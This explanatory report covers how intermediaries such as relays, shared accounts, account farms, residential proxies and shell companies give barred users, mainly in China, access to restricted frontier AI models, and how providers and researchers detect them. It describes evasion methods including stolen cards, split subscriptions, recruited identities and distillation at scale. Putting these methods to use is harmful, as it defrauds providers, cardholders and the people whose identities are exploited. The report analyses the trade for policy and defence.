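# How foreign actors reach restricted frontier AI models through intermediaries, and how providers detect them

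## What does it mean to restrict access to a hosted AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build such models and sell access to them, Anthropic as Claude, OpenAI mainly through its ChatGPT assistant, and Google as Gemini. Each company lists the countries it serves, and none of the lists includes China. Anthropic also refuses to serve companies controlled by a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. People in the excluded countries still use the models through intermediaries. An intermediary is anyone who stands between the provider (the company that runs the model and sells access to it) and the end user (the person or organisation that writes the requests and uses the answers).

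Customers with hosted access use a model over the internet without getting a copy of it. A model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the provider owns or rents. Every request goes through those servers, so the provider can refuse it, record it or close the account. Few users can run such models themselves. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Real Money, Fake Models* that many frontier models are proprietary or need more computing power than a user has.

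A provider can refuse future requests, but it cannot control text it has already sent. The recipient can use that text for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation legitimate and common when a laboratory makes smaller, cheaper versions of its own models, and illicit when a competitor uses it to acquire capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Anthropic is the injured party in its own account, so "illicit" is its own characterization, but how distillation works is not in dispute. A company that distils a hosted model gains some of the model's capabilities without obtaining its weights.

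### The ways in

The most familiar way to use a hosted model is through a consumer subscription, where a person pays a monthly fee to type into a website or an app. Developers more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model directly. The provider uses an API key, a secret string of characters, to identify which account to charge, usually by the amount of text sent to and generated by the model.

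Large customers can also buy access to a model through a cloud platform, a company that rents out computing power and resells other firms' models. Claude is on sale through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In mid-2026 Microsoft required a paid Azure cloud subscription with a valid payment method, and a project in one of two data-centre regions, in the eastern United States or Sweden. The region requirement applies to the project's location and doesn't restrict where the customer is. The cloud company collects the identity and billing records, so the model's developer depends on it for them.

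A licensed aggregator offers many providers' models through one account. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who has documented the Chinese resale market, says legitimate aggregators charge standard rates under transparent agreements with the providers.

### One request, from end user to model

When a programmer in a supported country sends a question to a hosted model with her own API key, the provider can link the key to her account and the details she gave at sign-up. For Claude, according to Qian, these include a phone number, a payment card and a matching billing address. The connection's network address (IP address) gives a rough location, and the request carries metadata, such as its timing and technical details of the software that sent it. The provider also necessarily receives the text of the question.

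These traces are very useful to investigators. When Anthropic attributed three distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories in February 2026, it cited network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But none of these shows who is using the model, because an address shows only where a connection came out onto the internet and a card shows only who paid.

Now suppose that the programmer builds a translation app and sells it to the public. The provider sees her company's account, payment card and server address, but only she might know who uses the app. This arrangement is lawful, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a customer to use Claude to power products for its own customers. The terms require the customer's users to comply with the policy on supported regions and make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic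 may also make reasonable requests for information to verify the customer's identity and its use of the service. Without Anthropic's express approval, the customer may not resell the service or use it to train a competing model.

A relay, also known as a transfer station or shadow API, is a server that forwards many customers' requests through accounts its operator controls and passes the answers back. The provider sees the relay's address instead of the end user's, Qian writes, and the account and payment also belong to the operator's side. To the provider, a relay can look much like the translation app. The two differ mostly in facts the traffic doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues class a service as a shadow API only if it gives indirect access to proprietary models, gets around the provider's regional limits, sells access on its own credentials or credits, and does not publicly document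 where it sends requests. By their criteria, a documented channel has a verifiable company behind it, issues corporate invoices and serves only authorised regions.

If the relay's operator forwards a request faithfully, its content still reaches the provider. The request runs on the provider's servers or on a cloud partner's, where the provider can refuse it. Qian therefore goes too far in arguing that American providers do not control inference (the running of the model) for users behind a relay. But the provider can no longer link the text to a person, and when many customers' requests are mixed together on one account, it may also be unable to tell which requests belong together. The operator can read full prompts and responses because they pass through its server. It can also send a request to a different model, in which case the provider never sees it.

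### What else can stand in between

Relays usually run on an account pool, a set of accounts that one operator controls and shares among many end users. The operator can spread traffic thinly across the pool and keep going when the provider closes some of the accounts. Anthropic reported that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms. This kind of sharing has broken Anthropic's rules wherever the users are, because an archived version of its terms already forbade customers to give anyone else their login, their API key or the use of their account.

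A residential proxy is a service that routes traffic through household internet connections, so the traffic appears to come from a home. This hides the sender's real location and can also hide that the traffic started at a commercial server. The proxy service does not need an account with the AI provider.

A botnet is a network of devices that someone controls through malware without their owners' consent. Traffic routed through such a device can also carry a household address, so an investigator who traces the address finds an unwitting victim.

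Published accounts often use "proxy" for both a relay, which supplies the account, and a residential proxy, which supplies the IP address. An operator can use both at once, so readers cannot tell from a report of "proxy" traffic alone which of the two the provider found.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is, before or during service. It can be as simple as sending a code to a phone. Qian reports that since April 2026, Anthropic has asked selected Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. These checks apply to the account holder, who may be a real person with no connection to the end user. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed people who had opened accounts for buyers they never met.

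### Restriction by country

A region restriction is a provider's refusal to serve people in certain countries. OpenAI and Google both use lists of permitted places. OpenAI says that it doesn't publish a list of unsupported countries, and that its API is unsupported in any location not on its published list. The table compares OpenAI's list, from *Supported countries and territories*, with Google's list for the Gemini API and AI Studio, Google's website for developers, as of June 2026.

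| Place | OpenAI API | Gemini API and AI Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau | No | No |
| Russia, Belarus | No | No |
| Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | Yes |
| Kosovo | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No |
| Ukraine | Yes, "with certain exceptions" | Yes |
| Taiwan, Singapore | Yes | Yes |

The two companies agree on the places most relevant to what follows but differ on some others. Neither explains its decisions for individual countries, and a place's absence from a list need not reflect a judgement about security. OpenAI's API list omits Bermuda and Aruba, for example, but its *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes them. Google's list includes Antarctica.

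The terms that accompany providers' lists of supported countries differ more than the lists themselves. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that access its services from an unsupported place or offer access there. The warning about offering access is aimed at intermediaries. *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* adds that OpenAI will block customers who use payment methods from outside the supported countries, and that people who opened an account at home may have trouble logging in while they travel. Some still have this trouble after they return to a supported country. These cases are minor false positives, in which a legitimate account is wrongly treated as abusive, and OpenAI refers those it cannot easily fix to its support staff.

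Google's list has no such warning. It refers visitors to the terms of service and invites those outside the listed countries to try the Gemini API in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The list therefore covers one way to access Gemini, and Google may still offer access in an unlisted country through another.

Both companies restrict access by location. Neither list includes a test of the customer's nationality or ownership. Anthropic also started by restricting location. In March 2025, it told prospective subscribers to Claude Pro, its paid consumer plan, that they had to be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one. The limits also applied on other companies' platforms. For example, Anthropic (2024) restricted use to the countries it supported in its terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud.

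These restrictions are contractual, and the usual penalty for breaking them is loss of the account. Export and sanctions law is separate, and Anthropic's commercial terms address it in its own clause. A provider can also refuse customers whom the law would let it serve. Governments sometimes intervene directly. In June 2026, the US commerce department moved to block foreign access to Anthropic's newest models by order (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

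### Restriction by vetting

For some of the most capable models, a provider may approve customers individually. Claude Mythos Preview was on Microsoft's platform in mid-2026, but an Azure subscription alone did not give customers access. Microsoft told them that Anthropic alone decided who could use the model, with priority for defensive cybersecurity work. Unlike a country list, which admits everyone it does not exclude, this kind of vetting blocks everyone the provider has not approved, so an ordinary account is not enough, however it was obtained.

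### Restriction by ownership

Under an ownership rule, a provider refuses to serve companies whose majority owners are based in a restricted country, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic announced one in September 2025. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to its commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), but that restriction did not apply to their subsidiaries in supported countries. The Decoder reported that the new policy covered those subsidiaries too.

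Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations whose ownership structures subject them to control from places where Anthropic does not permit its products, including any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Most later accounts give only the percentage, but control is the general test and majority ownership is one case of it, so a stake of 50% or less does not automatically clear a customer. The majority test depends on where the owning companies are headquartered, not on the nationality of founders or staff. "Indirectly" covers a parent that holds its stake through another company, though Anthropic does not explain how it would discover or count a stake held through a long chain of companies.

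Anthropic's page is dated 4 September. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) dates the statement to Friday, 5 September, which is the date generally used for the rule. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the rule took effect immediately and also covered customers on third-party clouds.

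Anthropic wrote that firms controlled by authoritarian states face legal duties that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these duties are hard to resist wherever the firms operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It warned that these firms' subsidiaries could use its models to build applications that end up serving hostile militaries and intelligence agencies. It also warned that they could use the models, through distillation and other techniques, to advance their parent companies' AI and compete with American and allied companies. The second concern is commercial as well as security-related.

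OpenAI and Google restrict access differently from Anthropic. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed in July 2026 that they supplied advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and presents the sales as a gap in American export controls. Google responded by pointing to its "strong protections" (Combs, 2026, *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*). Singapore is on both companies' lists of supported countries, so a location test admits these customers, while Anthropic's ownership test would exclude any Singapore unit majority-owned by the same parents. Different providers' counts of "unauthorised" Chinese use are therefore not directly comparable.

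## Why can a restriction on companies fail to reach the actual user?

Providers apply location tests and ownership tests to the account holder, who may not be the person writing the requests. The argument that such restrictions leak starts from that gap. It has five premises:

1. The restriction binds the account holder.
2. The provider observes accounts and connections, not end users.
3. An account holder can pass access on at almost no cost.
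4. Enough barred users will pay for it.
5. An operator can replace a banned account for less than the account earned.

Barred users therefore keep their access to the models, but a provider or a government could change any of the conditions that allow this.

### Whom the rule binds and whom the provider sees

The region restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms also applies to the customer's own users, and Anthropic can suspend the customer's access if they breach it. But the contract is only between Anthropic and the customer. A programmer in Shenzhen who pays a relay in yuan has no agreement with Anthropic and no account for it to suspend. The contract also limits the customer's financial liability. Apart from a duty to cover certain third-party claims, damages exclude lost profits and are capped at the fees paid over the previous twelve months.

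Anthropic has since widened the wording. From 12 November 2026, its usage policy forbids customers from profiting from personal accounts, reselling subscriptions through proxies or misstating who their end users are. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) that the policy also covers the end users of products built on Claude. The penalties are warnings, limits on speed and volume, suspension and termination, all of which still apply to an account.

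A restriction on companies would reach barred users if they faced a penalty of their own under an enforced law. China has a law that might do this. Qian notes that AI services offered in China without registration and a security assessment are illegal, which makes most relays illegal too, but she sees little sign that Beijing wants to keep its developers away from American models.

Even when a user connects through a relay, a provider can learn something about that user from software running on the user's own machine, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers. In July 2026 the press reported that Claude Code contained hidden code that could flag users who were based in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called this an experiment from March against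 account abuse and distillation, and said that stronger safeguards had replaced it. Anthropic would learn far more if every intermediary had to pass on a verified identity for each of its users, but its terms do not require this.

Even a provider's own statistics are hard to interpret if it doesn't know who the actual users are. Qian points out that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and she clearly suspects that many of those users were in China. She may be right, but a small, rich city full of technology companies would rank high anyway, so the figure can't show which explanation is correct.

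### What it takes to pass access on

Sharing a login is easy, but someone has to pay for the usage. A customer billed by the amount of text loses money on every request he forwards unless someone reimburses him, while a flat-fee subscriber can forward requests at no extra cost until he reaches his limit. Qian describes operators who split one $200 subscription among several users because the same usage would cost far more at the pay-as-you-go rate.

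Lenders also take a legal risk. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbids them to help anyone else break its access rules and requires them to cover losses caused by their breach. Lending an account currently demands little of the lender, but that would change if Anthropic actually pursued lenders for those losses, or if the service worked only for the person who opened the account.

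There is plenty of evidence that barred users want access, but much of it is weak. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that Claude Code has become popular among programmers in China despite the restrictions. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district, who said that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to American models. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, 2026) opens with what appears to be the same building and links to The Information's article, so the two accounts are probably one piece of evidence.

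A firmer figure comes from September 2025, when Anthropic announced the ownership rule. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". If the estimate was sound, companies under Chinese control had been paying Anthropic substantial sums, but it doesn't show how many of them later paid an intermediary.

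Some restricted companies may not have sought access at all. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told AFP that the rule's immediate commercial effect might be modest, since the companies concerned had already been choosing Chinese models. In July 2026, Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code at work after the reports about the hidden code, according to AsiaOne's unnamed source. Bans by Chinese employers can reduce demand without the provider's help, and better Chinese models would reduce it too.

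Some users may be willing to pay only because relays are cheap. Qian puts relay prices at 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones, and a hobbyist who buys at a tenth of the list price might not buy at full price. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, attributes such discounts to fraud that gets resellers their tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) free or nearly free. The demand investigators see today therefore depends partly on a supply of very cheap accounts. If accounts became expensive, the fourth premise would weaken along with the fifth.

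The evidence is thinnest on whether operators can replace banned accounts profitably. When Anthropic banned accounts in the distillation campaigns, others took their place within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Qian gives the same timescale for setting up a new relay. But profitability depends on the price of a new account, how much it brings in each day and how many days it lasts, and neither source compares those amounts. Hackaday reports Lenhard's view that added friction raises fraudsters' costs and encourages them to look for an easier target. If he is right, friction can make replacement unprofitable for the operators with the lowest margins while it stays profitable for others.

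Some barred users would still get access even if the premises about payment and replacement were both false. Those premises describe a market for access, but a company with its own people abroad can get access through those people instead of buying it.

### One firm and four accounts

Engineers at a hypothetical software company headquartered in Shanghai want to use Claude. The table shows four possible account holders. In every row, the Shanghai company is the one that benefits.

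| Who holds the account | Does a country list catch it? | Does an ownership rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm itself, in Shanghai | Yes | Yes |
| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | No | Yes, if the provider learns who owns it |
| An unrelated, locally owned reseller in a supported country | No | No |
| A freelance contractor living in a supported country | No | No |

Anthropic announced its ownership rule to cover subsidiaries, but network traffic doesn't show who owns a customer. In July 2026, ten months after the announcement, the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial and ByteDance were still getting around the ban through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs (services that hide where a connection starts). The Decoder and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* both relay that one report. According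 to Free Press Journal, Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

American export controls have had the same problem. Just Security cites a finding by the risk-intelligence company Kharon that Chinese technology companies named on an export blacklist set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks.

Anthropic's November 2026 revision of its regional policy settles some variants of the example. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reports that the policy bars organisations registered in an unsupported country, whatever the citizenship or location of their staff. The Shanghai firm's engineer therefore isn't allowed to use Claude for the firm from an office in Singapore. According to The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*, the policy also covers companies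 that are majority-owned or controlled by individuals in unsupported regions. This would include the Singapore company if the firm's founder owned it in his own name while living in Shanghai. The majority test announced in 2025 mentioned only owners that were companies. Anthropic described the revision as a clarification of existing rules.

The reseller passes both tests honestly, since its stated location is true and its owners are local. But it breaks the ban on resale without approval and, since November, the ban on misstating end users. Those rules concern what a customer does with the account, so Anthropic can't enforce them by checking sign-up details and has to detect the conduct instead.

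The freelancer is harder to classify. The Geek reports that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company is not barred merely because of his nationality, and the same reasoning should apply to a Chinese citizen abroad. The freelancer in the example, however, works for a barred firm without being on its staff or owned by it. If he gives the firm his login, he breaks the ban on sharing. If he uses Claude himself under the commercial terms and sends the firm finished code, he is handing over output that those terms say he owns. He would be in breach if he were helping the firm train a competing model, but for ordinary software it is hard to say that the firm has had access to Claude, even though it has had some of the benefit.

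### A matching trade for each control

Qian's May 2026 article argues that every layer of control American AI companies have added has produced a corresponding layer of evasion. Location blocks created business for people who could route traffic across the border. Phone checks were followed by a trade in foreign numbers, and card requirements by a trade in payment cards. She expects people to evade live identity checks with forged documents, synthetic faces and real people recruited in poorer countries. Each control makes access harder or more expensive, so anyone who knows a way around it can sell that knowledge.

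Her evidence, drawn from public listings, developers' discussions and informal conversations, is stronger for the older controls than for the newest. For the biometric trade, her main precedent was Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises, where buyers could get scans harvested in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. That example shows that such a market can exist, but Cheng's interviews with Indonesians who opened Claude accounts for strangers are more directly relevant. "Produced" also seems too strong a word in some cases, because sellers of phone numbers and identities serve many kinds of fraud, and some of them probably just found a new customer. Even if a trade exists for every control, it may supply fewer accounts, at higher prices, than buyers would like.

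Qian also sees the intermediaries as a mass market that operates in public and extends well beyond a few laboratories, with customers who include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. She objects that officials and companies treat them as something those laboratories designed for extracting American models. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese entities using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and Anthropic had described a network of 20,000 accounts in similar terms two months earlier.

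She argues persuasively that the market is broad, but this fits Anthropic's findings better than she allows. According to Just Security's summary of those findings, the laboratories used commercial proxy services, and the large network deliberately mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests to make the pattern harder to spot. A relay with thousands of ordinary customers would produce the same mixture without anyone planning it. Investigators could interpret the unrelated requests as deliberate disguise or as ordinary customers' traffic, and their interpretation affects the remedy. The sanctions Just Security proposes on three laboratories might deter those laboratories, but would leave hobbyists' demand, and the relays that depend on it, largely unchanged.

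### From leaking to failing

If all five premises are true, some barred users keep access. The restriction can still be worth having if it reduces the share of barred use that gets through, makes access more expensive, less private or less reliable, or lengthens the delay before users first get in or return after a ban.

How much leakage is tolerable depends on what the restriction is for. Qian observes that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could plausibly use the same methods as a blocked developer. He might need only a few answers, so the restriction could fail even if the rate of leakage were very low. Distillation, by contrast, requires many exchanges. Anthropic counted more than 16 million in the three campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, and halving such a number would leave the copier with less to train on. A company that wants to build a product on Claude needs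 dependable service for years, and a relay that may shut down next week can't provide it.

Just Security is more critical, calling private defences "triage" because they impose no legal or commercial consequences on the companies that benefit. That criticism is fair if the aim is deterrence. But the same article's account of American controls on advanced chips suggests that a restriction can keep much of its intended effect despite frequent evasion. It describes how smuggling, front companies and offshore computing have undermined the controls for years, yet it treats China's shortage of those chips as a real constraint. It cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. The controls may not explain all of that gap, and chips are harder to smuggle than passwords are to share.

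Any such benefit has to be weighed against the revenue the provider gives up, the legitimate users it shuts out and the people whose identities the evasion trade exploits. Outsiders have little data for measuring the net result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that when users described a new round of identity prompts in posts dated 11 November 2026, some said they had paid for access for a year or longer. If those users were in China, the restriction took a long time to reach them, but a Chinese passport holder may live in a country Anthropic serves. By 12 November Anthropic had not published the total number of identity checks or account closures.

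## How do resellers and shared accounts pass access on?

People a provider never approved can gain access to a frontier model through someone else's account in several ways. Two friends may split a subscription, a company may resell many developers' models under agreements with those developers, or a stranger may run a relay that hides its customers. The table compares these arrangements by the facts an investigator would want, though a provider sees only some of those facts.

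| | Shared account | Licensed aggregator | Covert relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the account | One of the users | The aggregator or its customer | The operator or a supplier |
| Does the provider know? | Usually not | Yes | No |
| How users pay | They split the bill | Standard rates, with an invoice | Prepaid credit, often to an individual |
| Who could identify the end user | The account holder | The aggregator | The operator, if anyone |
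| Rules it breaks | The ban on sharing logins | None, if it keeps to its agreements | The bans on sharing, resale and use from barred places |

An investigator can't tell which of these they have found from the software alone. A firm can install a relay program to manage its staff's use of an account it holds legitimately, and from outside, its server may look just like one that sells access to strangers. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't count a gateway as a shadow API if people run it with their own credentials.

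Some sellers hand over a whole account instead of forwarding requests. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that sellers offer ready-made accounts on shopping sites and messaging channels, while relays buy access to Anthropic's API outside China and distribute it to users inside. Someone who buys an account logs in himself, so the provider sees his connection and may notice that it doesn't fit the account's history, whereas a relay's customer never connects to the provider. The article also says that Chinese users often complain of sudden suspensions from Claude despite their precautions, which would give them a good reason to switch to relays.

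### A chain of separate trades

Relay operators can buy most of what they need. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which retells Qian's investigation, lists account farms that acquire accounts in bulk, platforms that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, resellers of unused quota, identity brokers and payment processors. Some of the identities belong to real people whom recruiters paid.

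Advertising shows more directly how these trades fit together. Team Cymru, a threat intelligence company, examined the program that most of the relays it found were running. The program's public page lists 26 commercial sponsors, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026). Fifteen sell access to models through relays, seven sell residential proxies, two sell AI accounts, one runs a delivery network for relay traffic, and one resells tools that make images and videos. Suppliers evidently consider relay operators worth paying to reach.

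Little is known about who the operators are. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs, 15 of them run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. Only one had a valid corporate registration in China. Eleven used open-source programs that manage keys, route requests and support further resale, so a new operator doesn't have to write this software.

The same study has the best evidence on academic buyers, because academics publish what they use. Zhang and colleagues traced the 17 services to 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. The search started from papers with public code, so it cannot show how academics compare in number with programmers or companies. There is little evidence on corporate buyers, because companies have less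 reason to reveal a supplier that breaks a provider's rules. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows the AI industry, says buyers usually want cheap tokens or a way around regional limits, and some collect data for distillation (Willison 2026, commenting on Vectoral's study of the relay market).

Secondary buyers never send requests to the original relay themselves. Some are smaller resellers who buy access from one relay and sell it on, so the first operator may know as little about the end user as the provider does. Others may buy logs of customers' prompts and the model's answers. Qian's article for ChinaTalk says these logs "may have become a commodity", with uses ranging from model training to targeted fraud.

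Because of this division of labour, closing one relay achieves little. If a provider bans every account that a relay uses, the account farm loses one customer among many, and the seller of phone numbers may not notice. The relay's customers can move to a competitor, and the operator can buy more accounts and start again with the same free software. An operator who had created the accounts, written the software and built up the customer base alone would lose much more. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote. The closures cut off researchers who depended on those services, but the suppliers and the software remained available to everyone else.

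Specialisation also creates shared weaknesses. Relays that buy from the same account farm can lose their accounts all at once if the provider learns to recognise that farm's accounts. Relays running the same program also share technical traits, which let outsiders find them in large numbers.

### Counting relays from outside

Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of internet scanning data. Its count later passed 80,000, the figure in the September 2026 headlines. The later count covers a longer period and may include servers that have since closed, so the difference doesn't show that the market grew sevenfold.

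The relays in the first count were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them. A provider that blocked all traffic from the most popular host would miss roughly nine relays in ten and also cut off that host's legitimate customers.

All but 58 of the 10,867 servers that Team Cymru's scan found ran one of two related programs by the same developer. Most of the services in Zhang and colleagues' study ran programs from a different family, which Willison names as the usual software in the market Vectoral studied. The scan may therefore have missed a large part of the trade. It could also have counted servers that aren't used to sell access, such as a relay that a company runs for its own staff. The first error would make the count too low and the second would make it too high, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which is larger.

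The main claim that the relays help users in China depends on traffic records for a much smaller group, a cluster of relays that Team Cymru examined at a few American hosting companies. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in the cluster, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7 terabytes. Seventeen relays also sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4 gigabytes.

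Such records show which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much. They don't show the prompts or the answers, and Markovic reports that Team Cymru could not confirm whether the activity was distillation or another form of abuse. He notes that the large volume of data sent to Anthropic could be consistent with large-scale automated querying.

The 58-to-1 ratio of uploads to downloads is ambiguous evidence of distillation. A company that wants to copy a model needs its answers, so one might expect a larger share of the traffic to flow back. Programming assistants send much more than they receive because the model keeps no memory between requests. The assistant has to resend the conversation and the relevant code each time, sometimes to get back a change of a few lines. Ordinary programmers could easily produce a ratio like this, but so could a distiller interested in how Claude handles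 long programming tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the Chinese traffic reached Anthropic. Even if all 81 gigabytes came from the addresses in China and Hong Kong, they would be less than one per cent of what those addresses uploaded. The rest may have gone to other providers, cloud platforms or further relays, and some of it may have been unrelated to AI. An address in Hong Kong also does not establish who was using it.

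Team Cymru produced all these figures, and it sells the kind of data they are based on. It has given the relay addresses to the affected providers, which are better able to check them because they can compare the addresses with their account records.

### How access can sell for a tenth of the price

The figure of one tenth of the official price has at least two separate origins. One is Qian's investigation, which Tom's Hardware and many others have repeated. Another is The Information's report of 2 October 2026 on the resellers in a Beijing office building. The headline of a Korean professor's column about that report, 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, gives the price as 10 per cent of the official one.

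Some offers are much cheaper still. *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, by skybrian, quotes a passage from Vectoral's study about a package that bought the equivalent of $3,333 in official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the package cost around $60, or less than two per cent of the official price. Vectoral describes this as roughly "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which must be wrong, because the buyer would then be paying far more than the official price. The 0.13 is the price in yuan per dollar of usage (425 divided by 3,333).

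To sell this cheaply, a relay operator must get usage worth far more at official prices than he spends. If he charges a tenth of the official price, he needs ten dollars' worth of usage for every dollar spent to break even. At two per cent, he needs fifty. Bans make this harder, because if a provider closes a monthly subscription halfway through the month, the operator gets about half the usage for the same money.

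Operators can offer such low prices in several ways, all of which leave someone else bearing most of the cost. Willison's post and the passages that skybrian quotes describe the abuse of trials and payments. Qian's work adds split subscriptions, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low prices partly to substituted models and the resale of customers' data.

| Where the saving comes from | Who bears the cost |
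|---|---|
| Free credits meant for new customers | The provider |
| A flat-fee subscription divided among many users | The provider, which priced it for one person |
| Stolen cards, or payments reversed after use | The cardholder, the bank or the provider |
| Another company's unprotected customer-service chatbot | That company |
| A cheaper model sold under an expensive model's name | The relay's customer |
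| Sale of customers' prompts and answers | The relay's customer |

These methods leave different traces. Free credits are small, so an operator who relies on them needs a constant supply of new accounts, which is why account farms exist. An account opened with a stolen card is likely to be shut down once the cardholder complains. A subscription split among several users can last longer because someone is paying for it, so the provider has to notice that what should be one person is working at all hours on unrelated projects. When a relay sends requests through another company's chatbot, the provider sees only that a legitimate customer's bill has gone up.

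The evidence for the sale of logs is weaker than for the rest. Qian wrote that logs "may" have become a commodity, whereas Tom's Hardware presents their resale as one reason prices stay low. An operator can copy the logs, but it is unclear whether selling them would bring in enough to cover a 90 per cent discount.

A low price per token can also mislead, because the relay counts the tokens. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. For one question that OpenAI's own API counted as 36 input tokens, two relays reported 4,416. Most of the extra tokens appeared as cached input (text the system has processed before), which may cost less than new input. Five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official service. They might have added hidden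 instructions to the requests or inflated the counts. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one of the five, where the customer paid for the extra tokens.

### Cryptocurrency and corporate contracts

Relays and their suppliers can separate the end user from the payment as well as from the account. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes middlemen who accept cryptocurrency without checking identity and then fund a legitimate account with the provider. The provider can trace the payment only to the middleman, not to the end user. Intezer, a security firm, was writing about cybercriminals, but the same service would hide a barred company or a hobbyist equally well.

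Cryptocurrency payments may help investigators identify a middleman's customers. Many cryptocurrencies record every transfer in a public ledger, so anyone who identifies the middleman's wallet can look for the people who paid into it. The provider can't identify that wallet from the payment it receives, so it would need help from someone who traces such transfers, a service Chainalysis sells. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (November 2026) presented cryptocurrency as facilitating a shadow market through which Chinese AI companies sidestep American export controls. "Export controls" is a loose description, since the rules that relays evade are mostly the providers' own terms.

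A shell company (one that exists on paper but does little business of its own) can similarly separate the payer from the user by signing an enterprise contract. The provider would see a registered company with an invoice address that pays on time, and none of the warning signs of stolen payment. But a shell that pays in full can't sell access at a tenth of the official price unless it also cheats its customers or gets an enormous volume discount. This route makes most sense for corporate buyers who care more about reliable service than price. These buyers may therefore be rather different from the people who use cheap relays, and measures against payment fraud would do little to stop them.

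### Do customers get the model they pay for?

If a relay secretly substitutes a cheaper model, its customer hasn't reached the restricted one, so a count of relay users overstates how many people have bypassed the region restriction. In three academic audits, researchers have tried to measure how often this substitution happens.

Zhang and colleagues audited three of their 17 services between September and December 2025, choosing them for their popularity and range of models, and tested eight models on each. The most striking gap was on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through the official API and about 37 per cent through the relays. Its score on a test of legal reasoning was also more than 40 percentage points lower through the relays.

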